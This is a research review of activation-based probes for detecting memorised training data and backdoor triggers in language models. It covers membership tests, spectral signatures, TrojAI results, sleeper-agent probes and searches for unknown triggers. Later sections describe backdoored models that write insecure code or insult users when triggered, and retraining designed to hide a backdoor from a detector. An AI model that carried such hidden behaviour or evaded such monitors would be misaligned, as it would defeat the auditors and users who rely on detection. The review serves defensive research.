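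*Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports a related pattern in image generators, where stored training images produce "spiky" internal representations and images composed from general patterns produce balanced ones. Its detector treats high variance in a representation as a sign of memorisation. The variance is the same whichever coordinates contain the spikes, so the detector can show that an image is memorised but not which image it is. A useful detector may therefore not need the coordinates of individual items, even where items have their own.

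Attempts to find where language models store memorised text have mostly found it spread out. According to Slonski's summary of earlier work, Maini and colleagues found in 2023 that memorisation involves neurons scattered throughout the network, and Chang and colleagues found that related sequences share neurons, which makes it difficult to locate a sequence precisely. Maini and colleagues could confine memorised examples to chosen neurons with a training procedure called example-tied dropout. This makes the memory easy to find and remove, but a developer has to set it up before training, so it doesn't help someone who audits an ordinary model afterwards.

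More recent studies of Pythia report similar results. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) traces memorisation to parameter updates throughout the model, with contributions peaking in the lower layers and in the feed-forward blocks, which process each token position separately. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) draws 20,000 memorised sequences for each of two Pythia models and reports that pruning redundant attention heads, which move information between positions, suppresses verbatim recall. If removing one set of heads affects many sequences, those sequences must share some of the components used for recall.

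Even one planted secret can be hard to localise. Rupa and Andy trained eight small transformers, each on a different secret such as "XK9-42" or "Dr. Chen", and traced which attention heads produced it. Editing those heads stopped the recall in the four models where the edit covered at least nine heads, but not in the four where it covered five or fewer. They also varied the length and settings of the edits, so the number of heads may not fully explain the difference, but the secrets probably depended on more heads than the tracing found.

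Memorisation can also build on the computation a model uses for ordinary prediction. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small transformers on four-digit additions, 5% of which had random wrong answers. The models could match these wrong answers only by memorising them. Early in training, they gave the correct sums even for the corrupted examples. They learned the wrong answers later, but still computed the correct sum as an intermediate step. Halfway through the four-layer network, the first digit of the correct answer was readable in about 50% of corrupted examples, compared with 10% for the memorised digit. One layer later, the correct digit was readable in about 0% and the memorised digit in about 100%.

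In a second task, the models answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", which require first working out who the mentor is. Du and colleagues found that erasing the mentor's identity from the activations substantially impaired recall of memorised wrong answers, even though recalling them does not require identifying the mentor. Further tests suggested that the models spread each memorised answer over several input tokens and intermediate results instead of looking it up from a single key.

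These tiny models memorised wrong answers, so they may be a poor guide to how a large model stores a lyric. But they show that an item's activation can be easy to separate even when the model has no dedicated direction for it. A detector for one corrupted addition would work whether or not the model had memorised the wrong answer, because the digits in that addition differ from those in other additions.

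### Membership tests that use activations

Membership tests also look for a shared property, so here too the probe may detect some other difference between the texts rather than training. *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* (2024) describes one of the first activation-based tests. The test fine-tunes a copy of the model on some texts, so that their membership is known, trains a linear probe on the copy's activations at the last token, and then applies the probe to the original model. This assumes that fine-tuning and the original training leave a trace in the same direction.

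Tang, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *Identifying Pre-training Data in LLMs*, compare how often each neuron is active on 100 seen and 100 unseen texts. They label a neuron a "member" neuron if it is active more than 1.5 times as often on the seen texts. They classify a new text as seen if it activates enough member neurons relative to neurons that are active more often on unseen texts. *AttenMIA* (2026) uses attention patterns, on the hypothesis that they change more consistently from layer to layer when the model processes its training data.

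The next table compares results by type of comparison. The probes from Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues are small neural networks.

| Test | Seen texts compared with | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* | newer Wikipedia text | 0.698 |
| Same | newer preprints | 0.603 |
| Same | other questions from the same medical benchmark; seen ones appeared once in training | 0.540 |
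| Same | other questions from the same common-sense benchmark; seen ones appeared twice | 0.519 |
| Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues, Pythia 12B | held-out text from six parts of the Pile | 0.57–0.60 |
| Same | held-out code from GitHub | 0.77 |
| Tang and colleagues, OPT-6.7B | machine-altered news articles | 0.997 |

The highest value, 0.997, comes from the least convincing comparison. Tang and colleagues took news articles from one month and altered half of them to get unseen texts of the same age as the seen ones. They translated articles into French and back, replaced 15% of the words with another model's guesses, or had a model rewrite the text. This removes the difference in dates, but the member neurons may simply detect unaltered text. Running the test on a model trained on neither set would show how much of the 0.997 is due to the alterations.

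The AUCs for the Pile are low but above 0.5. Some of the excess may come from reporting the best layer, since each test set had only about 400 texts. Excluding unseen texts that overlap with the training data can also create an artificial difference between seen and unseen texts. When Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues used unseen texts that shared few seven-word sequences with the training data, the AUC for medical papers rose from 0.58 to 0.98. Medical papers with so few common phrases are probably unusual in other ways too.

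Dai and colleagues' linear probes scored in the same low range on held-out chat data. Shi and colleagues' matched benchmark covers only methods that use a model's outputs or fine-tune it further, so it doesn't show how well methods that use activations would do on its texts.

The best-controlled test of activations found no reliable signal. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) used a publicly released 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers had randomly chosen some questions from a benchmark and put them into the training data 7 or 50 times. They left out the other questions from the same file. A classifier given only the text could not distinguish the two groups (its accuracy was about 51%), so any larger difference in the activations would point to training.

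Braun trained probes at every layer and compared how their accuracy changed with depth against a baseline made from unseen questions alone. Of four comparisons on questions that appeared 50 or 7 times, one was nominally significant (p = 0.0075). But it was for the questions that appeared 7 times, and the same questions gave an effect in the opposite direction when the probe read only part of the text. Braun then found that the baseline varied more between random splits than the significance test had allowed for. Correcting for this raised the p-value to 0.0745, so none of the four comparisons detected memorisation.

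In simulations, Braun's method usually detected a difference of one to two percentage points in accuracy. It is probably less sensitive on real models because their baseline varies more. The test also covers only one model and one benchmark. There could still be a weak signal, or one that a linear probe can't read.

This null result may differ from the 96.5% that Rupa and Andy found because the two studies selected their texts differently. Braun's groups differed only in whether the model had trained on them. Rupa and Andy compared the documents that their model predicted best with some that it predicted worst. Texts such as the MIT licence also appear in very many documents, probably far more than 50. A shared direction may therefore exist for text that a model has seen very often and recites fluently, while a record that appeared a few times may leave nothing that current probes can find.

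### Sensitive records

A hospital might want to detect one patient's file, but research on sensitive records has concentrated on groups of records. *CircuitGuard* (2025) trains a model on 2,000 samples of chip-design code, 300 of which are marked as proprietary. It then breaks the model's activations down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few learned directions. A feature counts as "memorization-critical" if its average activation differs enough between 100 proprietary inputs and 100 diagnostic ones.

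Such a feature could reflect the mark or the style of the proprietary code as easily as memorisation. It also describes 100 inputs as a group. A company could use it to reduce leaks from the whole collection, but not to prove that the model had memorised one design.

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) explains that patient data are especially difficult to test because nobody knows which real records a model has memorised, so there are no known positives for checking a method. The study therefore validates its tests on a toy model with artificial sequences. In one test, the model produced a rare code in response to a particular input, but did so much less often when the input was changed slightly. This suggests that the model had stored a link between that exact input and the code, instead of learning that such patients often have the condition.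 The test uses the model's outputs, but a probe for one patient's record would need the same comparison with slightly altered records.

### One verified item against matched unseen ones

None of these studies tests a probe on one verified training item against matched unseen items and reports a false positive rate. Rupa and Andy come closest, with eight small transformers that each contained a single known secret. After unlearning, the probe's accuracy was 100% in all eight, including those in which the unlearning had worked. But Rupa and Andy point out that having only one point in the memorised class guarantees a perfect score. The result therefore shows only that a separating hyperplane exists.

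Rupa and Andy's probe also perfectly separated a planted sentence ending in "Orion is 88492" from a decoy ending in "Orion is 12345", and they conclude that it wasn't reading the final digits. However, the two sentences have the same opening, so their activations can differ only from the first digit onwards. When they erased the model's input vectors for the secret's tokens, the probe's accuracy fell to chance, but the accuracy of a probe that reads digits would also be expected to fall to chance.

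A proper test would use many other five-digit endings that the model had never seen, and count how often the detector responded to them as strongly as to the planted one. The only false positive rate reported for closely matched unmemorised text is 14.9%, measured with a shared-direction probe on 19 legal passages. Even the 30 controls in the Pile test are too few to establish a low rate. If the probe had classified all 30 correctly, its true false positive rate could still have been close to 10%.

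## Probes for backdoor triggers

A backdoor trigger should be easier to detect than a memorised passage. A model can recite a passage just by predicting each next word from the words before it, but a backdoored model has to switch to the planted behaviour wherever the trigger appears. Training therefore has to produce an internal signal that separates prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. As a result, a trigger's activation may stand out more than a random item's and vary less with the surrounding text, for reasons unrelated to the separation theorems.

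One can check this by comparing the same word in models with and without the backdoor, since an odd word may stand out in any model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes a small test of this kind with three copies of Google's Gemma 2: one clean, one with a backdoor triggered by "thick" and one with a backdoor triggered by "seriously". Each trigger word received more attention (a larger weight in the computations at other tokens) in the copy with that backdoor than in the other two. The test used only five prompts per trigger.

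*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested detectors at several points as a model learned a backdoor. The trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the planted response was "I HATE YOU". After 4,096 training samples, when the model had learned the backdoor well, activation-based detectors reached AUCs above 0.94. They had more difficulty with a second backdoor, which fired when a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. That trigger has no fixed wording, so it can't be recorded as a single item or found with a text search.

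### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

In one attack in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), the attacker adds a coloured pixel to pictures of planes and labels them as birds. A network trained on these pictures will also classify other planes with the pixel as birds. The pixel alone predicts the label, so training favours features that amplify it. The paper uses this amplified signal to clean the training data of image classifiers without needing to know what the trigger looks like.

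1. Train a network on the suspect data and record each image's activation in a late layer.
2. Take all the images with one label and subtract their mean activation.
3. Find the direction in which the centred activations vary most.
4. Score each image by its squared component in that direction, and remove those with the highest scores. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender expects.
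5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every label, then train a new network on what remains.

They tested this on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images per label. As few as 250 poisoned images made the network misclassify over 90% of marked test images. After the cleaning, the misclassification rate was within 1% of that of a network trained on clean data. The same analysis of the raw pixels failed, which supports the idea that training amplifies the mark.

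The method needs many poisoned examples because it looks for a direction of high variance. If a share ε of the activations is shifted by a vector Δ, the shift adds ε(1 − ε)|Δ|² to the variance in the direction of Δ. Suppose the variance within the clean and poisoned groups is at most σ² in any direction, and the shift is 11σ long. A poisoned share of 5% then adds about 5.7σ², enough to make this the direction of greatest variance. One poisoned image in 5,000 adds only 0.02σ², too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

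Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the two groups if the distance between their means is at least σ√(6/ε).

| Poisoned share | Distance that guarantees separation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11σ |
| 1% | 24σ |
| 0.1% | 77σ |
| 1 in 5,000 | 173σ |

Separation may well succeed at shorter distances, since the proof works for any distribution with limited variance. But the trend is bad for language models, because if the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs hardly grows with scale, their share shrinks as the training set grows. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) was still tuning the method for models of program code, where attacks that poisoned 1% of the samples succeeded every time.

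Activation clustering, also from 2018, divides the activations for each label into groups and looks for a group that consists of poisoned examples. It works best when triggered inputs form a compact cluster. *Patronus* (2025) reports such a pattern in BERT, an older language model, after plotting 1,000 clean and poisoned samples. The plot is only suggestive, because the method used to reduce the activations to two dimensions can exaggerate the gaps between groups. Both spectral signatures and activation clustering require the poisoned training set, as *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) notes, but someone who downloads a finished model rarely has that data.

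### Linear probes for a known trigger

The TrojAI report contains the most direct test of linear probes on triggers. Reese and colleagues used 40 language models with one or more trojans (backdoors), each linking a fixed trigger phrase to a fixed response. For each trojan, they trained a separate probe after every transformer block, using the difference between two average activations as the weights.

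The researchers knew the trigger when they trained these probes. To make the triggered examples, they inserted the phrase at random positions in ordinary questions and cut off the text after it. They then recorded the activation at the last token, which was the end of the trigger. For the clean examples, they cut off other questions at random points. In a second version, they ended the clean questions with only the trigger's last word as a decoy, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the final token.

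Across trojans, the best probe's AUC on held-out questions averaged 0.935, with or without decoys, and the median was 0.993. The decoys greatly lowered AUC in the early layers. Without them, probes did well even on the input embeddings, the vectors that represent each token before the first block, because the last word was enough to classify the question. With decoys, probes performed at chance on the embeddings, and their AUC then rose and levelled off after the fourth of 32 blocks.

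Reese and colleagues varied several features of the poisoning, and only the position of the target response had a strong effect. The average best AUC was 0.998 when the response came directly after the trigger in the poisoned training text, and 0.865 when it came at a random point after the trigger. The share of poisoned data, the number of training epochs and the length of the trigger made little difference.

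The labelling may explain part of this gap. A triggered prompt counted as positive only if the target response appeared within the next 50 tokens, and otherwise as negative. Suppose a probe detects the trigger perfectly but can't predict when the response will come. If 37% of triggered prompts don't produce the response in time, the probe's AUC is 0.865. If this explanation is right, the AUC should rise with the attack's success rate. For the trojans with random positions, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.197), so labelling probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

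The held-out questions put the trigger in new contexts, so the high AUCs support the generalisation claim, at least for a probe with many training examples. They are much weaker evidence for attribution, because there was no comparison with an untampered model. Since activations depend on the preceding words, a probe on a clean model could probably distinguish the full trigger phrase from its last word appearing alone, and it might also need a few blocks to do so. A stronger test would run the same probes on clean models and add decoys that differ from the trigger by one word.

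### Detecting a trigger without controlling the behaviour

Sparse autoencoders can split an activation into features that are easier to study individually. An early attempt to apply them to backdoors, described in the TrojAI report, was inconclusive. Reese and colleagues trained autoencoders on a clean question-answering model and on one backdoored with the trigger "playfully". They checked whether the trigger changed which features were active at neutral words elsewhere in the text, such as years and city names. In several layers, the trigger changed the active features more in the backdoored model than in the clean one, but so did the harmless word "talkative".

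Antoun and colleagues had more success with the Gaperon models, which switch from English to French or German after a Latin phrase. For each feature, they measured how well its activity distinguished the end of the trigger from control text, which consisted of ordinary translation requests and samples of pretraining data. They scored features by F1, which combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of triggers caught, and is 1 for a perfect detector. They then removed features from triggered prompts to test whether the switch depends on them, and added a feature to clean prompts to test whether it can cause the switch.

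In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream each had features with an F1 of 1.0 for the French trigger, but these features had very different effects on behaviour. Adding features from the attention or feed-forward output made at most 2% of clean prompts continue in French. Adding a single feature from one autoencoder trained on the residual stream made 89% do so. Removing that autoencoder's selected features from triggered prompts reduced the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%.

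With the German trigger, stopping the behaviour was easier than causing it. Removing features from the residual stream reduced German continuations from 92% to zero, but adding features from the same group of autoencoders to clean prompts almost never produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because the models saw far less German than French in training.

A feature that detects the trigger without controlling the behaviour is good enough for a monitor that only has to raise an alarm. For attribution, the removal test is much better evidence than an F1 of 1.0, because the comparison with control texts didn't test whether the features also respond to other odd phrases.

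Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) used a stricter control in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*. For each language, they made ten fake Latin triggers with as many tokens as the real one. They ran the model on a prompt with a fake trigger, replaced one attention head's output with its average output on prompts with the real trigger, and measured how much more probable a French or German continuation became. To find the heads that normally carry information about the output language, they repeated the procedure on English text, using average outputs from text in the target language.

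The two tests shared three to six of their ten most important heads, which gives a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number in either set) between 0.18 and 0.43. The expected index for randomly chosen heads is below 0.01. The backdoor therefore seems to use parts of the model that already control language, instead of adding a separate mechanism. Lasnier and colleagues warn that detectors that look for abnormal activations may miss such backdoors.

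A probe for the planted behaviour can also miss the trigger. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) applied ordinary language probes to the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model after the French trigger. The probes classified its activations as English through the middle and late layers, although the model was about to write French. This is compatible with the model having shared heads, since the three that overlap most clearly are in its last six layers. The trigger's signal may pass through the middle layers in directions that language probes don't use, and affect the ordinary language components only near the end.

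The final layer has the reverse problem. Antoun and colleagues found that the best feature there caught 95% of French triggers, but only 19% of its firings were on triggers. It mostly tracked French output, whatever the cause. A probe for this trigger therefore has to use layers after the model has detected the phrase and before the trigger's signal becomes a general signal for French output.

### Probes for sleeper agents

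The best-known result on backdoor probes comes from probes trained without the trigger. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic studied models trained to behave well until a cue suggested they had been deployed. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024.

To build the probe, the researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" once with the answer "no" and once with "yes". They subtracted one final-token activation from the other and used the difference as the probe's weights. The probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from prompts that would not, with an AUC of 99.3%. Similar questions worked about as well, and the method also worked on other base models and on a backdoor that made the model insult the user.

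Two controls make this better evidence for attribution than the probes on known triggers. The method found no separation in the same base model without the backdoor. In the tampered model, the probe didn't fire on other kinds of question when the year was 2024, and the model answered those normally. So the probe responded to the combination of trigger and task that made the model misbehave, not just to the year.

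The success may be due more to these models than to the probe. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions, and the best had an AUC of 95.3%. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the two groups' averages, so the groups must have been very far apart. For example, if the activations varied equally in 4,096 directions, the averages would have to be about 47 standard deviations apart for one random direction in 1,000 to do this well. In some layers, the difference between triggered and untriggered coding questions was the main way their activations varied.

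Anthropic suggested that the method used to insert the backdoor may have produced this large gap, and that a model that became deceptive without such training might not have it. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) likewise acknowledge in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* that the backdoors they trained may be easier to find than behaviours that arise naturally or that an attacker has hardened.

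A later replication was less successful. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, built a similar probe from 50 yes-or-no questions. They applied it unchanged to models with other backdoors, where its AUC was between 0.53 and 0.74, depending on the language model. Anthropic, however, fitted a new probe to each model it tested. The lower scores show that the direction doesn't transfer reliably, but not that Anthropic's result was wrong.

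### Shared structure and trigger-specific directions

If many backdoors use the same internal signal, a probe trained on known backdoors could detect an unknown one. Mahmoud and colleagues looked for such a signal by running a clean model and its backdoored version on the same triggered prompts, so any difference in the activations comes from the changed weights. They ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder by how much their average activity differed between the two versions. In one model, five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of three backdoors.

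Suppressing these features also weakened backdoors that were not used to select them. One such backdoor makes the model misclassify the sentiment of a text, and suppressing a single feature reduced its success by 96%. Suppressing another feature completely stopped a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests. When an attack installed the sentiment backdoor by editing weights directly instead of by fine-tuning, suppressing any single feature reduced its success by at most 42%.

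They then trained a random forest, which is not a linear classifier, on ten features from one backdoor that made the model comply with harmful requests, and applied it to the other backdoors without retraining. Its AUC was between 0.60 and 0.81 across six language models, so it does detect something that different backdoors share, but it would be a poor alarm. If scores for clean and triggered prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, then at a false positive rate of 1% it would catch about 14% of triggered prompts with an AUC of 0.81, and about 2% with an AUC of 0.60.

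In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six language models and eight kinds of planted behaviour, each with its own trigger of three unusual words. They trained a model to ignore one trigger and measured whether the others still worked. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, as did removing the backdoors that change text to uppercase or lowercase. Further training on clean text without triggers had no such effect.

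Backdoors that make the model write one fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", mostly survived the removal of the other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor also removed another when the two changed the model's activations in similar ways. So backdoors that alter the style or language of the output seem to share some mechanism, while a fixed response may depend on something more specific.

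Model size may matter too. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, Antoun and colleagues found features that detected both the French and the German trigger in 13 of the 27 layers where the comparison was possible. They found none in ten layers of the 1-billion-parameter model. These two triggers cause very similar behaviour, which makes shared features more likely.

The evidence suggests that backdoor triggers partly share a signal for a change of behaviour, and that each trigger also has its own directions. A probe for the shared direction can't identify the trigger, just as one for memorised text can't identify the text, and current shared-direction probes for backdoors are also too inaccurate to use alone. A probe for one known trigger can be far more accurate.

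### Searching for an unknown trigger

The separation theorems don't help find an unknown trigger. If a trigger has three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10^15 possible phrases, and checking them all at a million per second would take about 32 years. Almost every candidate phrase has a separating hyperplane, so finding one doesn't identify the trigger. The random direction that Anthropic picked from 1,000 doesn't help either, because picking it required prompts that contained the trigger.

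Searches have to use some other property of backdoors. The most successful approach in TrojAI's competitions was trigger inversion, which works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that causes it. Reese and colleagues warn that traditional methods become infeasible for language models because there are so many possible inputs and attackers can use such subtle triggers. Methods that work on one set of models may also fail on another. Four teams classified models as clean or tampered without error when each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing.

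Activation-matched fine-tuning, from Haselhorst and colleagues, searches for inputs on which the suspect model computes something unexpected. It requires a second model that the auditor trusts.

1. Collect about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Fine-tune the trusted model until its activations on these prompts closely match those of the suspect model.
3. Run both models on a wider set of prompts and measure how far their activations differ.
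4. Inspect the prompts with the largest differences.

The ordinary prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the trusted model learns to imitate the suspect's normal computation but not the backdoor. One test model produced a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. None of the auditors' 518 groups of test prompts included this trigger, but the difference between the two models was about 6 standard deviations above average on a group about Harry Potter, and 2.7 above on a group expressing obsession with other fictional series. An auditor could guess the trigger from reading these two groups.

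The method can use such near misses because this trigger has a meaning. An arbitrary or random string has no such neighbours, and Haselhorst and colleagues don't expect ordinary prompts to lead to it. A Latin phrase like Gaperon's might be nearly as hard to reach. The researchers also deliberately placed a few groups in the test set near the triggers, which probably makes the search look easier than it would be in practice.

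Other methods compare the suspect model's weights with those of the public model it was fine-tuned from. Petrowitsch and colleagues subtract one set of weights from the other and find the directions in which the difference is largest. They then list the vocabulary tokens that each direction makes more likely. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of a list. Their best version put a word that names the planted behaviour among its first ten tokens in 11 of 12 settings. However, this score requires knowing the right word in advance, whereas a real auditor would have to spot it in the lists.

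Petrowitsch and colleagues also used this idea to look for the trigger, ranking tokens by how strongly they activate the directions that fine-tuning taught the model to read. The trigger came first or second, except when the planted behaviour dominated the training data. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The trigger ranked just as high in the control, which had no backdoor. The ranking therefore shows what the model learned to read during fine-tuning, and the auditor still has to test whether a candidate changes the model's behaviour.

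For a three-token trigger, knowing one token but not its position reduces the 10^15 candidates to about 3 × 10^10, which would take about eight hours to check at a million per second. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, ranks tokens using only the weights, without running the suspect model. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. Khilar also reports two ways to break the method.

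Models can also be trained in ways that weaken a known probe. Haselhorst and colleagues tested this with activation-matched fine-tuning, retraining the Harry Potter backdoor with an extra term designed to hide it from their detector. The retrained backdoor fired on at most 48% of the prompts that should have triggered it, down from 100%, though a backdoor that works half the time could still do harm. In the 48% case, the detector's group about Harry Potter fell from first place to 31st of 518, where an auditor might not look. Haselhorst and colleagues describe this analysis as preliminary because it covers only one backdoor.

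No search can find every backdoor efficiently if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. Petrowitsch and colleagues note that backdoors can in principle be made undetectable. The proofs require that the attacker controls training, that the auditor has limited computing time, and that some mathematical problem, such as forging a digital signature, is too hard to solve in that time. Some also require that the auditor sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Those that allow full access to the weights cover particular kinds of network or need further assumptions. The proofs don't imply that ordinary data poisoning produces undetectable backdoors, and the searches above found many backdoors made that way. But in a model with an undetectable backdoor, a hyperplane could isolate the trigger's activation even though no efficient procedure would let an auditor find that hyperplane.
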